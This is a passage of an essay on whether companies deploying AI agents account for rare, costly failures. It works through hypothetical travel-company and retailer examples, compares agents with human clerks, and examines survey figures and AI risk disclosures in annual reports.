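Competition can be a good reason to accept more risk. Suppose the travel company would lose $500,000 a year in business to cheaper rivals if it did without the agent. Launching is then worth $1.5 million a year more than not launching, and the break-even probability of the $30 million loss rises from 3.3% to 5%. The company has still counted the risk, but it accepts more of it because not launching has become worse. If every rival does the same, prices fall, customers get most of the savings, and each company still bears the risk.

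Tomei and colleagues describe a less rational version. They value an investment as its expected return minus a penalty for uncertainty:

risk-adjusted value = E(X) − λ × σ(X)

E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is its standard deviation, and λ measures how much the company dislikes uncertainty (a different λ from the one in the insurance premium). For the travel company at a 1% chance of disaster, E(X) is $0.7 million and σ(X) is about $3 million, so the agent is worth having only if λ is below about 0.23. Tomei and colleagues argue that during periods of hype, companies act as if their λ were lower than it is, or underestimate σ(X). They cite the poor financial results of many AI investments as a sign of this, but those are project failures, which are weak evidence about severe ones.

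Competition explains why a company launches an AI system early much better than it explains why the company launches without limiting the possible losses. Capping the system's daily refunds might take an engineer a few days, and no rival gains much in that time. So if companies in fiercely competitive markets launch early but with tight caps, competition is probably the reason for the early launch. If they also leave out the caps, someone has overlooked the possible loss or doesn't expect to pay for it.

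### What the 60% figure measures

Trout and colleagues report that 60% of business leaders slowed their use of AI for fear of errors. The figure comes from Apotheker's article for the World Economic Forum. Apotheker attributes it to chief executives rather than business leaders in general, and writes that they had "intentionally slowed implementation due to concerns over potential errors and malfunctions". If all 640 chief executives answered, this is about 380 people.

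That phrase is Apotheker's description of the result. BCG's slides give the wording of many of the survey's questions but not this one, so it is unclear whether chief executives picked the reason from a list or agreed with a ready-made statement, which people tend to do easily. A two-week delay to one chatbot and a year-long halt to every agent could both count as slowing down.

The survey's other results are mixed. "Lack of control or understanding of AI decisions" was among the top three worries of 41% of respondents, down seven points in a year, while 38% chose technological failure, up six points. Only 6% of companies planned to reduce investment if AI did not deliver the financial results they wanted within a year.

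BCG also describes about 70% of chief executives as "pragmatists", who invest only when they see clear value and low risk. This figure isn't strong evidence that most companies account for severe failures, because BCG formed the group by statistical clustering on five variables, none of which measures how much risk a company accepts. The variables were AI's share of the transformation budget, the share of staff trained, the chief executive's weekly hours spent learning about AI, their state of mind about it, and their confidence that it will pay off.

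The cost of delay is another way to judge the 60%. If the travel company postpones its agent by six months, it gives up about $500,000. The delay is worthwhile as protection against the $30 million loss alone only if it lowers the total chance of that loss by at least 1.7 percentage points. At 1% a year, the total chance over three years of service is about 3%, so the delay would have to remove more than half of it. That is possible if the company spends the time building controls. But a limit on bulk cancellations takes days to build, so most companies that wait for months are probably worried about more common problems, such as wrong answers and annoyed customers.

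Asking what changed during the delay would show whether a company was dealing with severe failure or routine error. It was dealing with severe failure if it came back with narrower permissions, even if nobody there used the term, and with routine error if it came back with a higher accuracy score.

### Clerks and older software fail too

An agent replaces people or older software that also made mistakes, some of them very large, so a business case should count only the difference between the agent's mistakes and theirs. In August 2020 Citigroup meant to send about $8 million in interest to the lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but sent nearly $900 million of its own money instead. Three people had approved the payment in the bank's software. Some lenders refused to return about $500 million, and the bank did not win a court ruling until 2022.

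Suppose the travel company's staff got 0.8% of cases wrong, compared with 0.5% for the agent, and had a 0.2% chance each year of cancelling 40,000 bookings by mistake.

| Expected yearly loss | Staff | Agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine errors | $320,000 | $200,000 | −$120,000 |
| Mass cancellation | $60,000 | $300,000 | +$240,000 |
| Total | $380,000 | $500,000 | +$120,000 |

If the agent's $2.0 million benefit covers only staff time, its true gain is $1.08 million. A business case that left out both the agent's and the clerks' failures would show a gain of $1.2 million, which is closer than the $0.7 million it would show if it counted only the agent's failures.

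The comparison with clerks favors the agent much less for severe failures, because clerks are slow. At two minutes each, 40,000 cancellations would take one person about 1,300 hours, and colleagues would notice long before the end. Staff could cause the same loss only through a tool that cancels in bulk, so tail risks are usually better compared with those of older software, like Knight Capital's. Unlike clerks, copies of one model can also make the same mistake at many companies on the same day.

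A company can use the human-baseline argument honestly only if it has a baseline. Forrester suggests asking whether anyone can explain how a person makes the decision today, and treats "I'm not sure" or "It depends" as a warning. If the travel company measured its clerks' errors before replacing them, it may have made a considered decision to leave out the agent's errors. Otherwise, somebody probably thought of the argument afterwards.

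### A limit instead of a guess

Even a company that takes severe failures seriously may be right to leave their probability out of its business case. Suppose the retailer caps the agent's refunds at $100,000 a day and sends any further refunds to staff, which costs $40,000 a year in overtime on busy days. The worst three-day weekend now costs $300,000 instead of $20 million. Another retailer guesses that the chance of disaster is 0.1%, enters an expected loss of $20,000 in its business case, decides that a cap isn't worth $40,000 and launches without one.

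| True yearly chance | Expected cost with a guess of 0.1% and no cap | Expected cost with a cap and no guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $20,000 | $40,300 |
| 1% | $200,000 | $43,000 |
| 5% | $1,000,000 | $55,000 |

If the guess is right, the first retailer has overspent by about $20,000. If the guess is ten times too low, which would not be unusual for a figure like this, the second retailer's expected cost is nearly five times the first's. With the cap, the probability hardly matters, as long as the payment software enforces the cap and the agent has no other way to send money.

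Paying $40,000 a year for the cap to avoid a $19.7 million loss makes sense only if the yearly chance of that loss is above 0.2%, so the first retailer is acting as if it believes the chance is that high, whether or not anyone there has said so. An outsider can look at what a company gives up for a limit to help judge whether the limit is deliberate. The retailer's $200 limit on single refunds was copied from its rules for clerks and cost nothing extra, so it is weak evidence that managers have a large loss in mind. A limit that slows the agent down on its busiest days, and that managers keep when someone complains, is much better evidence.

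For some agents, neither a guess nor a limit is worth the effort. If an agent only drafts replies that a person sends, and its worst mistake would cost $50,000, even a 5% yearly chance of that mistake adds only $2,500 to the expected annual cost. Leaving that out is reasonable. The omission becomes dangerous if someone later gives the agent access to payments and nobody revisits the business case.

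### AI in company filings

Companies listed in the United States have to describe their material risks in their annual reports, and far more of them now mention AI. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a material AI risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin et al., 2025) examined over 30,000 annual reports from more than 7,000 companies, including many smaller ones. The share that mentioned AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to 43% in 2024.

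Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that many disclosures were generic or gave no details of what the company was doing about the risks, and that companies most often mentioned legal and competitive risks. Competitive risk includes the danger that rivals will use AI better, so some of these companies are warning shareholders that they may adopt AI too slowly.

Lawyers also have a reason to list a risk that nobody in the company is managing. US law gives companies some protection from shareholder lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, if they published the forecasts with meaningful warnings. Adding a paragraph about AI costs almost nothing and could save the company a lot of money. The rise from 12% to 72% could therefore have happened even if no company changed what its agents are allowed to do.

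Drafting a generic disclosure paragraph about AI might still do some good, because someone has to ask the business what AI it uses, and directors and their insurers may read the answer. But generic paragraphs don't let outsiders compare companies, so Tomei and colleagues want standardised AI disclosures.

To test whether companies that disclose the risk of severe AI failures also count it in their decisions, a researcher could compare companies whose agents can move money with companies whose agents only write text. If the two groups use much the same language, the disclosures reflect legal habit. The researcher could also check whether a company rewrites its disclosure in the year it gives an agent access to payments. The most convincing disclosure would state the largest sum an agent can pay out without a person's approval, because a company can't truthfully publish that figure without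 having set the limit.
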